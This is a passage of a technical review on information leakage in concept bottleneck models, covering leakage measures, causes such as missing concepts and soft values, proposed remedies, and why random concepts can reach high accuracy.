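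Makonnen and colleagues' measure for the whole set, I(Y; Ĉ | C), would be 1 bit here, but it is harder to estimate. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their losses. On synthetic data, the estimate depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, although conditional mutual information cannot be negative. They also suggest dividing the measure by I(Y; X | C) to get the share of the missing information that leaks.

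### Do the scores predict anything?

Parisini and colleagues validated CTL and ICL against the accuracy that models lose under intervention. They measured this loss as the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the CBM's own label predictor after correcting every concept. They computed it for soft and logit CBMs with six to nine values of λ on eight datasets. Some of these datasets were versions of the same task with weaker or stronger correlations between concepts.

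The correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. For ICL it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), an older measure that trains small networks to predict each true concept from the predicted value of every other concept, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL and ICL were also close to zero for hard, independently trained models, as they should be, but OIS was not.

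CTL's lowest correlation, 0.49, was on the skin lesion images in HAM10K. This accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so CTL is a weak guide to how any single model of this kind will respond to corrections. The validation also covers only one consequence of leakage. Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can leak and still respond well to interventions.

The scores do not work for models, such as the concept embedding model, that represent each concept as a long vector. The bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a vector would mix leakage with estimation error. For these models, Parisini and colleagues compared the vectors' information about the label across models, without subtracting the figure for the true concepts.

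### Complete and reduced concept sets

To measure the effect of missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on five datasets, first with all the concepts and then with some removed, keeping the labels the same. For each dataset, they also trained a label predictor on the true concept values to find out how accurately labels can be predicted from the concepts alone.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from all true concepts | Accuracy from the reduced set |
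|---|---|---|---|
| Majority task, correlated concepts | 2 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| dSprites (images of simple shapes) | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes (images of solid objects) | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| CUB (birds) | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

Parisini and colleagues trained soft joint CBMs with a low, an intermediate and a high value of λ on each dataset, which gave 15 comparisons. The models with reduced concept sets leaked more in 14 of them, meaning that at least one of the two scores was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower. At low λ, reducing the concept set barely lowered task accuracy, because leakage made up for the missing concepts.

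This is good evidence that missing concepts cause leakage, since each comparison changed only the concept set. But each dataset had only one reduced set, so the results cannot show how leakage grows as more information goes missing.

### Why a larger λ is not a cure

Raising λ penalizes distorted concept values more heavily, but it does not supply the missing information. In the majority task with correlated concepts, a CBM whose two concept values carry no extra information cannot exceed about 79% accuracy at any λ. Stronger concept supervision therefore cannot reduce leakage without lowering accuracy.

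The experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. Parisini and colleagues' models lost task accuracy at high λ when trained with reduced concept sets. Mahinpei and colleagues' two-concept model was more than 90% accurate for every λ up to 0.1, but its accuracy dropped significantly when λ was large.

A high λ did not remove leakage entirely either. As Parisini and colleagues raised λ, the leakage scores stopped falling before they reached zero. This is unsurprising, because very small shifts are penalized so little and because soft values can leak even when the encoder trains without the label, as in the task with odd and even digits. Training also became unreliable from about λ = 10. On the majority task, only three of five runs reached 90% accuracy at λ = 10, 20 or 50, and on 3dshapes the leakage of soft models rose again to well above its minimum.

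Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no more annotated concepts are available, the task is not suited to a concept-based model with that dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that when concepts are missing, a model needs some leakage to be accurate.

### Why the usual accuracy figures look excellent

Concept accuracy usually depends only on whether a value is on the right side of 0.5, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 doesn't affect it. The leaked information does raise task accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance.

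*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case, PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A predictor given the true concepts identified the class about 12% of the time, and hard CBMs managed 9% to 10%. But a standard soft CBM reached 71%, and two newer soft designs 72% and 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. Concept accuracy was 98% or 99% in every model. On CUB, where the concepts are sufficient, the hard models reached 72% to 73% and the soft ones 70% to 74%, so hard concepts do not always reduce accuracy.

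Alshami and colleagues found almost no CTL in the hard models and more in the soft ones. They suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy probably limits how much the soft models leak. Their results make this doubtful, since soft models with near-perfect concept accuracy beat the predictor given the true concepts by about 60 percentage points.

Models with the same high accuracy can also differ greatly. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on 3dshapes that differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01). Both reached 100% concept and task accuracy. When every predicted concept was replaced with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no task accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

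A simple check for leakage is to compare the model's accuracy with that of the best predictor that uses true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which the model's accuracy exceeds that predictor's. Higher accuracy is strong evidence of leakage, but a model that isn't more accurate could still leak, because the leaked information may only compensate for errors in the predicted concepts.

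*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* offers a more sensitive comparison. It trains one linear classifier on the true values of the few concepts least correlated with the label, and another on their predicted values. True values of weakly correlated concepts should be of little use to a linear classifier, so if the predicted values work much better, they probably contain leaked information.

### Removing more or fewer concepts

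Other recent experiments vary which concepts are missing, or how many. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs on CUB with different numbers of concepts and found that independent models, which limit leakage, lost more accuracy than leakier ones as the set shrank. With 22 concepts, an independent model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with a side-channel of 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. Their concept AUCs were almost equal, at 0.939 and 0.937. The accuracy gap shows how valuable the missing information is, but the side-channel let that information bypass the named concepts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those concepts leaked.

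Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, removed half of the CUB concepts and measured leakage with OIS. The score of a soft joint CBM rose from 4.7 to 13.0 when they removed a random half and to 16.3 when they removed the half that best predicted the label. The score of a hard, independently trained model rose almost as much, from 3.8 to 12.3 and 14.3. Independent training does not reward encoding the label in the concepts, so most of the increase probably reflects something other than the leakage that joint training rewards.

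Verghese and colleagues varied incompleteness more finely with their 80 sets of bird attributes, but they measured the harm from interventions and did not measure CTL or ICL. None of these experiments measured CTL while removing concepts step by step, so they don't show how quickly CTL rises as a concept set loses information.

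## Why can a model leak even when its concepts are sufficient?

If the concept set is sufficient, I(Y; Ĉ | C) is zero, so the predicted concepts add no information about the label once the true concepts are known. But the label predictor uses only the predicted values, and sufficiency does not limit what information each one can contain.

A model with a sufficient concept set can still leak in two ways. First, the value of one concept can carry information about another concept in the set. In Mahinpei and colleagues' model, which had all three concepts of the majority task, each concept's node predicted the other two with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67, where chance is 0.5. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this overlap can help correct errors, because the label predictor can recover a poorly predicted concept from the value of another. Second, when the input leaves doubt about a concept,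 its value can express more than the probability that the concept is present.

### The best prediction needs whole combinations of concepts

A short derivation shows what a model with a sufficient set would have to estimate. For any input x, the probability of a label is an average over all possible combinations of concept values:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | c, x).

Sufficiency means that p(y | c, x) = p(y | c), so

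p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | c).

A model with both factors on the right-hand side would predict the label as well as any model with direct access to the input, and leakage could not improve it. Under independent training, the label predictor learns p(y | c) from the true concepts. The factor p(c | x) is harder to learn because it is the probability of a whole combination of concept values. Most CBMs estimate a separate probability for each concept, and a hard CBM then multiplies them as if the concepts were independent given the input.

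Havasi and colleagues give the example of "fur" and "scales", which are mutually exclusive. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has one or the other, and each has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 25% chance of both, which is impossible, and a 25% chance of neither. If the task is to say whether the animal has any covering, a hard CBM answers "yes" with a probability of 75%, although the animal certainly has one. A soft CBM can learn that the two never occur together and add their probabilities.

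Adding works there because fur and scales exclude each other in every image. Suppose instead that each photograph shows a pair of socks, each sock is black or navy, and all four combinations are equally common. The light is too dim to tell the colours apart but good enough to see whether the socks match. The concepts are "left sock is black" and "right sock is black", and the label is whether the socks match. This set is sufficient because the true colours determine the label. Yet the correct probability of each concept is 0.5 for every photograph, so a label predictor that receives these probabilities can only guess.

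A jointly trained encoder can do better by outputting 0.51 for the left sock when the pair matches and 0.49 when it doesn't. This raises the concept loss by 0.0002 and can lower the label loss from 0.69 almost to zero, so the distortion can reduce the total loss unless λ exceeds about 3,500. The predicted colour of the left sock then fully reveals whether the socks match, even though its true colour carries no information about that. The concept list is complete, but the leaked information is a relation between two listed concepts, which separate probabilities cannot express.

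### Encoders that represent correlations

Havasi and colleagues' remedy is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another and uses the earlier values as additional input:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x, c₁) … p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

For a matching pair of socks, the encoder picks black or navy for the left sock at random and then gives the right sock the same colour. Every draw is a matching pair, so the label predictor can predict the label with certainty from hard concepts. Havasi and colleagues average the predictions from 200 such draws.

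Corrections also spread to other concepts. If a user says that the left sock of a matching pair is black, the encoder makes the right one black too. If the user instead corrects the right sock to black, which comes later in the order, the model still draws colours for the left sock at random, but it weights each draw by the probability of the correction given that draw, so a navy left sock gets a weight of zero.

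Havasi and colleagues tested the encoder on the complete set of 112 bird concepts. They measured concept accuracy as the share of photographs for which the encoder predicted all 112 concepts correctly.

| Model | All concepts right | Label right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
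| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model came within one percentage point of the best soft model without using soft values. Among the soft joint models, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised label accuracy by more than seven points but barely changed concept accuracy, as would be expected if the values had begun to carry extra information. The 0.1% in the fourth row looks worse than it is, because an encoder that got each concept right 94% of the time would get all 112 right only 0.1% of the time if its errors were independent.

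The table only partly supports Havasi and colleagues' claim that leakage causes the low concept accuracy of soft models. The encoder of the soft independent model never trains on task labels and has the same objective as the hard model's encoder, yet its concept accuracy was only 48.1%, compared with 68.0% for the hard model. Much of that gap may be due to training length, since the soft models trained for 60 passes through the data and the hard model for 150.

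The bird data may also overstate the benefit of the autoregressive encoder. Concept labels are set by majority vote within each species, so getting all 112 concepts right amounts to recognising the species. An encoder that learns which concepts occur together is therefore largely learning which species exist. On the hospital data, the autoregressive encoder raised the share of examples with every concept right only from 38.7% to 41.0%, and it increased the time for one pass through the data from 27 to 173 seconds.

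*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that represents correlations between concepts without ordering them. The encoder assigns each image to a mixture of hidden types, each with its own typical combination of concepts, and treats the concepts as independent within a type. For a matching pair of socks, it could give half the weight to a "both black" type and half to a "both navy" type. Learning that the left sock is black would then move all the weight to the first type, and an exact formula gives this update without sampling. On the bird data, the model identified 72.4% of species correctly, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard CBM and 67.5% for a soft one. It passes only hard concepts to the label predictor, and tests found no sign of leakage.

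Hard concept values (exactly 0 or 1) matter here as much as the correlations do. Parisini and colleagues expect encoders of this kind to reduce interconcept leakage, but warn that they do not prevent concepts-task leakage alone. If the label predictor trains on the encoder's output and the sampled values are not forced to be 0 or 1, they will generally still contain extra information about the label.

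Studies disagree on how much a complete concept set protects interventions from leakage. As Havasi and colleagues corrected more concepts, their soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse, and the models still made mistakes after every concept had its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga also used all 112 bird concepts, but every leaky model he tested improved with corrections, including some that had not improved when concepts were missing. The gains varied widely, and concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a long vector, gained very little unless their training included simulated interventions.

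### Leakage without joint training

The encoder in the sock example leaks because joint training rewards leakage. But an encoder can also leak when it was never trained on the label and outputs its best estimates of the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues' sequential model classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, although its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five" and the data contained no fours or fives.

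The estimate for "four" can leak information because it depends on an image's distance from the boundary between fours and other digits. It therefore varies with the image's position along one direction, even if every image lies on the same side of the boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the estimates with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "four" and −0.67 for "five". Position along this direction is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy, so the two estimates carried much of the information needed for the task.

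*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) illustrates the effect with points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the concept is whether a point lies above a horizontal line through the origin. Knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the label, because each side of the line has one cluster with each label. The last column below shows the soft value at the centre of each cluster if the encoder applies the usual S-shaped (sigmoid) function to a point's height.

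| Cluster centre | Above the line? | Label | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | no | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | yes | 1 | 0.88 |

The unrounded number identifies the cluster and therefore the label, but rounding it leaves only the concept. Lockhart and colleagues used a label predictor that takes a vote among the three most similar training examples. It was 85.6% accurate with unrounded (soft) values and 49.5% accurate with rounded (hard) ones.

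The concepts in these two experiments are not sufficient, but the geometry works the same way when they are. If we add the concept "right of centre" to the concept set for the clusters, the set becomes sufficient, because the label is 1 exactly when one of the two concepts is present and the other absent. But below the line, the soft value for "above the line" is still 0.12 for clusters on the left and 0.27 for those on the right, so it reveals the second concept and therefore the label.

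Rounding stops this but also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built another dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one label and clear for the other. A hard model reached 51.9% accuracy on it. They then left dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, running while the encoder made predictions, rounded each prediction and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, but the same method stayed at 49.7% on the four clusters. The average seems to convey the encoder's uncertainty without revealing where a point lies.

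Lockhart and colleagues regard this as soft prediction without leakage. It still meets the definition of concepts-task leakage, because the hard concept was almost useless for predicting the label, while the averaged value predicted the label 95% of the time. A user who saw a value of 0.5 would have no reason to think that the uncertainty itself had determined the answer.

### Weak supervision and rich encodings

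Parisini and colleagues identify further causes of leakage that do not depend on missing concepts. One is weak concept supervision (a low λ). The model of solid objects that did so badly when its concepts were corrected at λ = 0.01 had the complete list of concepts.

Another reason is that the encoding can hold more information than the concept labels. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a logit can be any real number. Raising a logit from 5 to 10 changes the probability from 0.993 to 0.99995 and the concept loss by less than 0.007. The label predictor can easily distinguish 5 from 10, so the encoder can store other information in that range with almost no effect on the concept loss. If the predictor received probabilities instead, the same information would have to fit into a difference of about 0.007.

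Parisini and colleagues trained a soft and a logit CBM on the majority task with correlated concepts, both with the full concept list and λ = 5. Concept and label accuracy were about 99% in each. When they corrected every concept, the soft model's label accuracy did not fall, while the logit model's fell by 30 points. They chose this pair because the two models' accuracies before correction were so similar, but their wider results are consistent with it. On every dataset, the lowest leakage they could reach was higher with logits than with probabilities.

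Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar effect under sequential training. In a small artificial task with three mutually exclusive concepts, a label predictor given the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 95.9% when it was given the encoder's unbounded outputs, and to 89.5% with outputs between 0 and 1. This concept set was insufficient, but the comparison shows that the output function alone can affect how much a model leaks.

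Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector, which can hold more information than a single number. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. No setting they tried produced the first effect without the second.

### When the label predictor is too simple

Designers often choose a linear label predictor because its weights are easy to read. If the true rule is not linear, the encoder can compensate by bending the concept values until a linear rule works. Take again the label that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present, which no linear predictor can always get right from the true values. Suppose that the encoder outputs these values instead:

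| True concepts | Predicted values | First minus second | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.49, 0 | 0.49 | negative |
| both | 1, 0.51 | 0.49 | negative |
| first only | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.02 | positive |
| second only | 0, 1 | −1 | positive |

Every predicted concept value is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear predictor that answers "positive" when the difference is below 0.25 is also always right. The distortion is large this time and adds about 0.67 to the concept loss, but with λ = 0.1 that adds only 0.07 to the total loss and can reduce the label loss by up to 0.69. If a user then replaces all the predicted values with true ones, the differences become 0, 0, 1 and −1, and the model gets only the "second only" case right.

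Parisini and colleagues tested this cause on three synthetic datasets, using a low, an intermediate and a high λ for each. They trained some CBMs with a linear label predictor on the original labels, which a linear rule fits, and others on new labels with added products of concepts. The models trained on the new labels leaked more in seven of the nine comparisons. Strong concept supervision generally did not make up for the linear predictor's poor fit to the new labels.

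The evidence is weaker for one of the three datasets, where the new label is positive when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2. Despite the product, this rule is the same as c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3, which a linear predictor can compute exactly. Yet Parisini and colleagues' linear predictor reached only 68.7% from true concepts, so either the formula in their paper is wrong or something else limited the predictor. The other two datasets, whose rules have higher-order products, don't have this problem.

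A more flexible label predictor removes the incentive to bend the values, but its reasoning is harder to follow.

### Requiring each value to hold only its own concept

All these causes exploit the same gap in the training objective: the concept loss does not penalise a value for holding more than its concept. To close the gap, Almudévar and colleagues add the requirement

I(Ĉⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0 for every concept j,

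so that once someone knows the true value of concept j, its predicted value reveals nothing more about the input. By the data processing inequality, such a value cannot tell more about the label, or about any other concept, than the true concept does. Both kinds of leakage are then impossible.

Their model, the Minimal CBM, approaches this condition with a third term in the loss. For yes-or-no concepts, the encoder outputs a number zⱼ, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With their settings, the training loss is

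L_Y + β L_C + γ Σⱼ ½ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where β and γ set the weight of the concept loss and of the new penalty. The penalty pulls all images with the same concept value towards the same number, whatever else they show.

The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number before passing it on, so small shifts in a number carry little information. If the encoder shifts a value up or down by 0.1 to signal something else, a predictor given the noisy value can guess the direction correctly only 54% of the time. A shift of 1 raises this to 84%, but the penalty is a hundred times as large. An ordinary soft CBM adds no noise, so its label predictor can in principle use even the smallest shift.

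A value can hold all the information about its concept and nothing else only if the input determines the concept. Suppose the same photograph could show a black or a navy sock. To meet the requirement exactly, the encoder would have to give this photograph the same output as black socks and the same output as navy socks. Black and navy socks would then have identical outputs, and the value would carry no information about colour. When the input leaves the concept uncertain, γ sets a compromise between keeping information about the concept and excluding other information.

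Almudévar and colleagues tested the model with incomplete concept sets, so their results bear only indirectly on sufficient ones. They measured how much the concept values reduce uncertainty about features left off the list, beyond what can be learned from the true concepts. On two sets of computer-controlled images, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the reduction was 28% and 18% for a standard CBM and zero for a Minimal CBM with a high γ. On CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs, the Minimal CBM lowered this figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Concept accuracy on the bird data dropped slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

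One of their results shows that the measure can miss leakage. The Shapes3D task is to name an object's shape, and the measured features were the colours of the floor and walls. With a low γ, the reduction for these colours was only 2.5%, but the model still named the shape correctly every time, compared with about 30% of the time for models with hard concepts. The encoder had nearly stopped passing on the colours but was evidently still passing on the shape.

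Galliamov and colleagues also penalise information, but they penalise all the information that the concept layer holds about the input. That total has two parts:

I(Ĉ; X) = I(Ĉ; C) + I(Ĉ; X | C).

The layer should hold the first part but not the second, so the penalty works partly against the concept loss. The penalty can also miss interconcept leakage. If one concept's value repeats information that another value already holds, the penalty doesn't rise, because the layer as a whole contains no more information than before.

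With the complete bird set, their penalty cut the Oracle Impurity Score of a soft joint CBM from 4.7 to 2.0, and label accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 73%. It is unclear how much leakage this removed, because even a hard, independently trained model scored 3.8. Galliamov and colleagues also found that unpenalised CBMs held less information about the input than penalised ones, yet had worse leakage scores. They conclude that compression alone doesn't help and that a model must first learn values informative about the label. This also suggests that the total information in the concept layer is a poor guide to leakage.

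### Alignment with the factors behind an image

An earlier proposal, *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), assumes that a few underlying factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position, generate each image, and that people understand some of these factors. It calls a model's concept values aligned if they meet two conditions. The first, disentanglement, is that fixing one factor fixes the corresponding value, even if the other factors change. The second, monotonicity, is that the value only rises or only falls as the factor increases.

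Disentanglement rules out the same leakage as Almudévar and colleagues' requirement, because a value that depends on only one factor cannot encode another. For concepts with more than two levels, monotonicity also rules out values that users would likely misread. For example, a value could depend on size alone but be high for small and large objects and low for medium ones, and few users would read it correctly.

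A GlanceNet learns such values by reconstructing the image from them, with labels for at least some of the concepts. It also has unnamed values that help with the reconstruction but do not reach the label predictor. The model rejects an input instead of classifying it if the input is far from every class it has learned or if it cannot reconstruct the input well. Marconato and colleagues added this step because they see leakage as a result of unfamiliar data. In their version of the digit experiment, the model is trained on fours and fives and then given other digits, which it can reject.

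Rejection would not have helped in Mahinpei and colleagues' original version, because the training and test images contained the same eight digits, so nothing in the test was unfamiliar. The same is true of the sock and cluster examples. On familiar data, whether a model leaks depends only on whether it achieves alignment.

Leakage is harder to prevent when concepts depend on one another. A later paper on the same framework, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), says that GlanceNets prevent leakage on familiar data but are insufficient when the true concepts are not disentangled. It adds that GlanceNets need a moderate number of annotations and that the factors behind an image may not match the concepts people use.

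In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) aim to learn correct concepts without assuming that the concepts are independent. They start with an existing method that recovers the variables behind a set of images, but without names and possibly on a different scale. They then use a small number of labelled examples to match each variable to a named concept. For the simplest version, they prove that this matching is correct with high probability and state how the error shrinks as labels are added.

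The proof assumes that the first stage has separated the variables perfectly and that the correlation between any two variables is below 1/14, or about 0.07. This is more lenient than requiring independence, but the correlation between concepts such as "black wings" and "black tail" would usually be far higher. A second version can handle more complicated relations between variables and concepts, but its guarantees hold only as the number of labelled examples grows without limit.

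### The conditions together

A model does not leak if each predicted value depends on the input only through its own concept. Whether a model can do this and stay as accurate as an ordinary network depends on both its concept set and its design.

| Condition | Concerns | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts contain all the information about the label that the input has | Concept set | The encoder can improve the label by passing on information from outside the list |
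| The input settles the value of each concept | Concept set | A value cannot hold all of its concept and nothing else |
| The encoder represents which concepts occur together | Model | Training rewards an encoder that hides correlations in separate values |
| The concept values have no more room than the concept labels need | Model | Extra information fits in at little cost, even without joint training |
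| The label predictor can express the true rule from concepts to label | Model | The encoder bends the concept values to make a simpler rule work |
| Training penalises whatever a value holds beyond its own concept, or rounding removes it | Model | Values can satisfy the concept loss and still carry other concepts |

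## Does a larger concept set reduce leakage?

A larger concept set can reduce leakage because it leaves out less information about the label. With soft values, it can also increase leakage, because each added concept gives the encoder another number that can carry information other than the concept's value.

Adding a concept whose value the input determines either shrinks the gap I(Y; X | C) or leaves it unchanged. This fits the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, in which soft models usually leaked more when they had fewer concepts.

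According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura blamed leakage on a bottleneck too small for the information in an image and proposed adding unnamed concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added a free node of this kind to their majority-task model, but the named nodes still leaked.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a larger concept set reduces leakage. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) drew random subsets of different sizes from the concepts of two image datasets. Models with flexible label predictors became more accurate as the set grew. The paper attributes this to the extra information in larger sets, but more leakage would raise accuracy in the same way. Models that predict with logical rules became less accurate as the set grew, probably because a single wrong concept can make a rule fail.

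### Prediction error and the number of concepts

*A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) derives a formula for how the size of a concept set affects prediction error. The formula is for models that use a pretrained network such as CLIP, which converts images and phrases into lists of d numbers called embeddings. An image's embedding lies close to those of phrases that describe it. A concept is a direction in the embedding space, and its value for an image is the position of the image's embedding along that direction.

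The label is a number that depends linearly on the embedding x, without noise: y = ω\*x. There are n training examples, whose embeddings vary equally in all directions. A baseline model fits a linear predictor to the whole embedding by least squares, and the concept model does the same with the |C| concept values. The misspecification term, ε, is the squared length of the part of ω\* that no weighted sum of the concept directions can reproduce. According to the theorem, the expected squared errors R of the two models are related by

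R(concepts) = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] R(baseline) + n [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε.

The formula covers cases with n ≤ d. Its first term shrinks with fewer concepts, because the predictor has fewer weights to learn. The factor multiplying ε grows with the number of examples and reaches 1 when n = d. A small set is therefore better when examples are scarce, and a larger one is better when they are plentiful, if it lowers ε.

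The formula's exact values are unreliable because the proof uses a rule for inverting matrix products that does not hold in general. For d = 512, |C| = 50, n = 100 and ε = 0, the formula gives an error of 0.66, but the true error is zero because 100 noise-free examples are enough to determine 50 weights exactly.

The qualitative conclusion still holds. The table below uses standard least-squares results and assumes normally distributed embeddings, orthogonal concept directions, and an ω\* of length 1.

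| Model | Error with 50 examples | Error with 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 concepts, ε = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 200 concepts, ε = 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Whole embedding, 512 numbers | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs. They trained on 40 to 10,000 images with sets of 20, 30 and 50 concepts. The smaller sets did better when there were few training images, and the larger sets did better when there were many.

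The theorem describes prediction error, not leakage. It doesn't compare the scores with true concept values. An ε of zero means only that the scores determine the label, and scores for meaningless concepts can do that too.

### Why random concepts can give high accuracy

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the label is positive when z₁ is larger than z₂. Take two arbitrary concepts, a = z₁ + 2z₂ and b = 3z₁ − z₂. Neither has a meaning, but 3b − 2a = 7(z₁ − z₂), so a linear predictor that answers "positive" when 3b exceeds 2a is always right. This works because a and b together determine z₁ and z₂, just as any d linearly independent combinations of d numbers determine all of those numbers.

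Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how close a smaller number of random directions comes. For any linear score with weights w on the embedding, the best linear predictor that uses k random concept values has an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. With 512 dimensions, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. Classification often needs fewer, because small errors in the scores don't matter as long as the correct class still has the highest one.

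Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, made concepts by drawing one to five random English words and used CLIP to score bird photographs from CUB against them. With 512 concepts, the random words identified species as accurately as attributes proposed by GPT-3 did. Accuracy fell only slightly with 256 concepts, but the random words did much worse with 64. Yan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of random words are nearly orthogonal, so a large set of them preserves almost all of the image embedding.

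Their results also show how much the choice of concepts matters in a small set. A search that used the species labels found 32 attributes that gave 60.3% accuracy, only 4.9 points below the 65.2% from 312 attributes.

In another comparison, a classifier using CLIP's scores for eight attributes from CUB's own list identified 12.6% of birds correctly, compared with 4.0% for one using human yes-or-no labels for the same attributes. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human labels, but leakage could also contribute.

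A proposition in *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the general result for classification. If a linear predictor can separate the classes using the embeddings, it can very probably still do so using on the order of d random concepts. In the paper's experiments with 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings, 64 random phrases gave about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for a linear predictor using the whole embedding. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 1,000 random phrases gave 72.8%, while two CBMs with meaningful concepts reached 72.9% and 73.1%, so the names of the concepts made almost no difference to accuracy.

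In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to linear encoders. If the encoder multiplies the embedding by one matrix and the label predictor multiplies the result by another, the two steps amount to a single multiplication. With enough concepts, the model is then a linear predictor on the embedding. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

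When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the encoder, replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The model's accuracy now depended on which concepts it had, but information could still leak through the relevant ones. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models, which also learn from an ordinary classifier's outputs, still need testing for leakage.

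### Random concepts with hard values

Rounding removes most of the detail from each value, but a long list of hard concepts can still describe an input closely. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on handwritten zeros, ones, sixes and sevens, where the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Each concept was true for every image on one side of a random hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the space of possible images in two. They used sequential training, so the task could not influence the concept values.

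| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft values | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

The last column is better evidence of leakage than the accuracy with hard values, and its values rise with every increase in the number of concepts. The accuracy with hard values is not a sign of leakage, because the side of a boundary an image lies on is informative about the digit. It shows that a list of concepts can be informative even if nobody could explain what any of them means.

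The task may have been unusually easy for random concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew every hyperplane coefficient from between 0 and 1, so each concept mostly measures how much ink a digit contains. Zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens, so the amount of ink is a good clue to whether the digit is even.

### The number of effective concepts

Random concepts do well when there are many of them, so Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models that use the same small number of concepts. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class, averaged across classes. If a model has three classes that use four, five and six concepts, its NEC is 5, however many concepts are on the full list. Designers can lower the NEC by penalising non-zero weights during training and then deleting the smallest weights.

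The next table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 for an untrained random concept layer, a label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM is Srivastava and colleagues' own model, and it uses an object detector to check that concepts appear in the training images.

| Dataset and source of the embeddings | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
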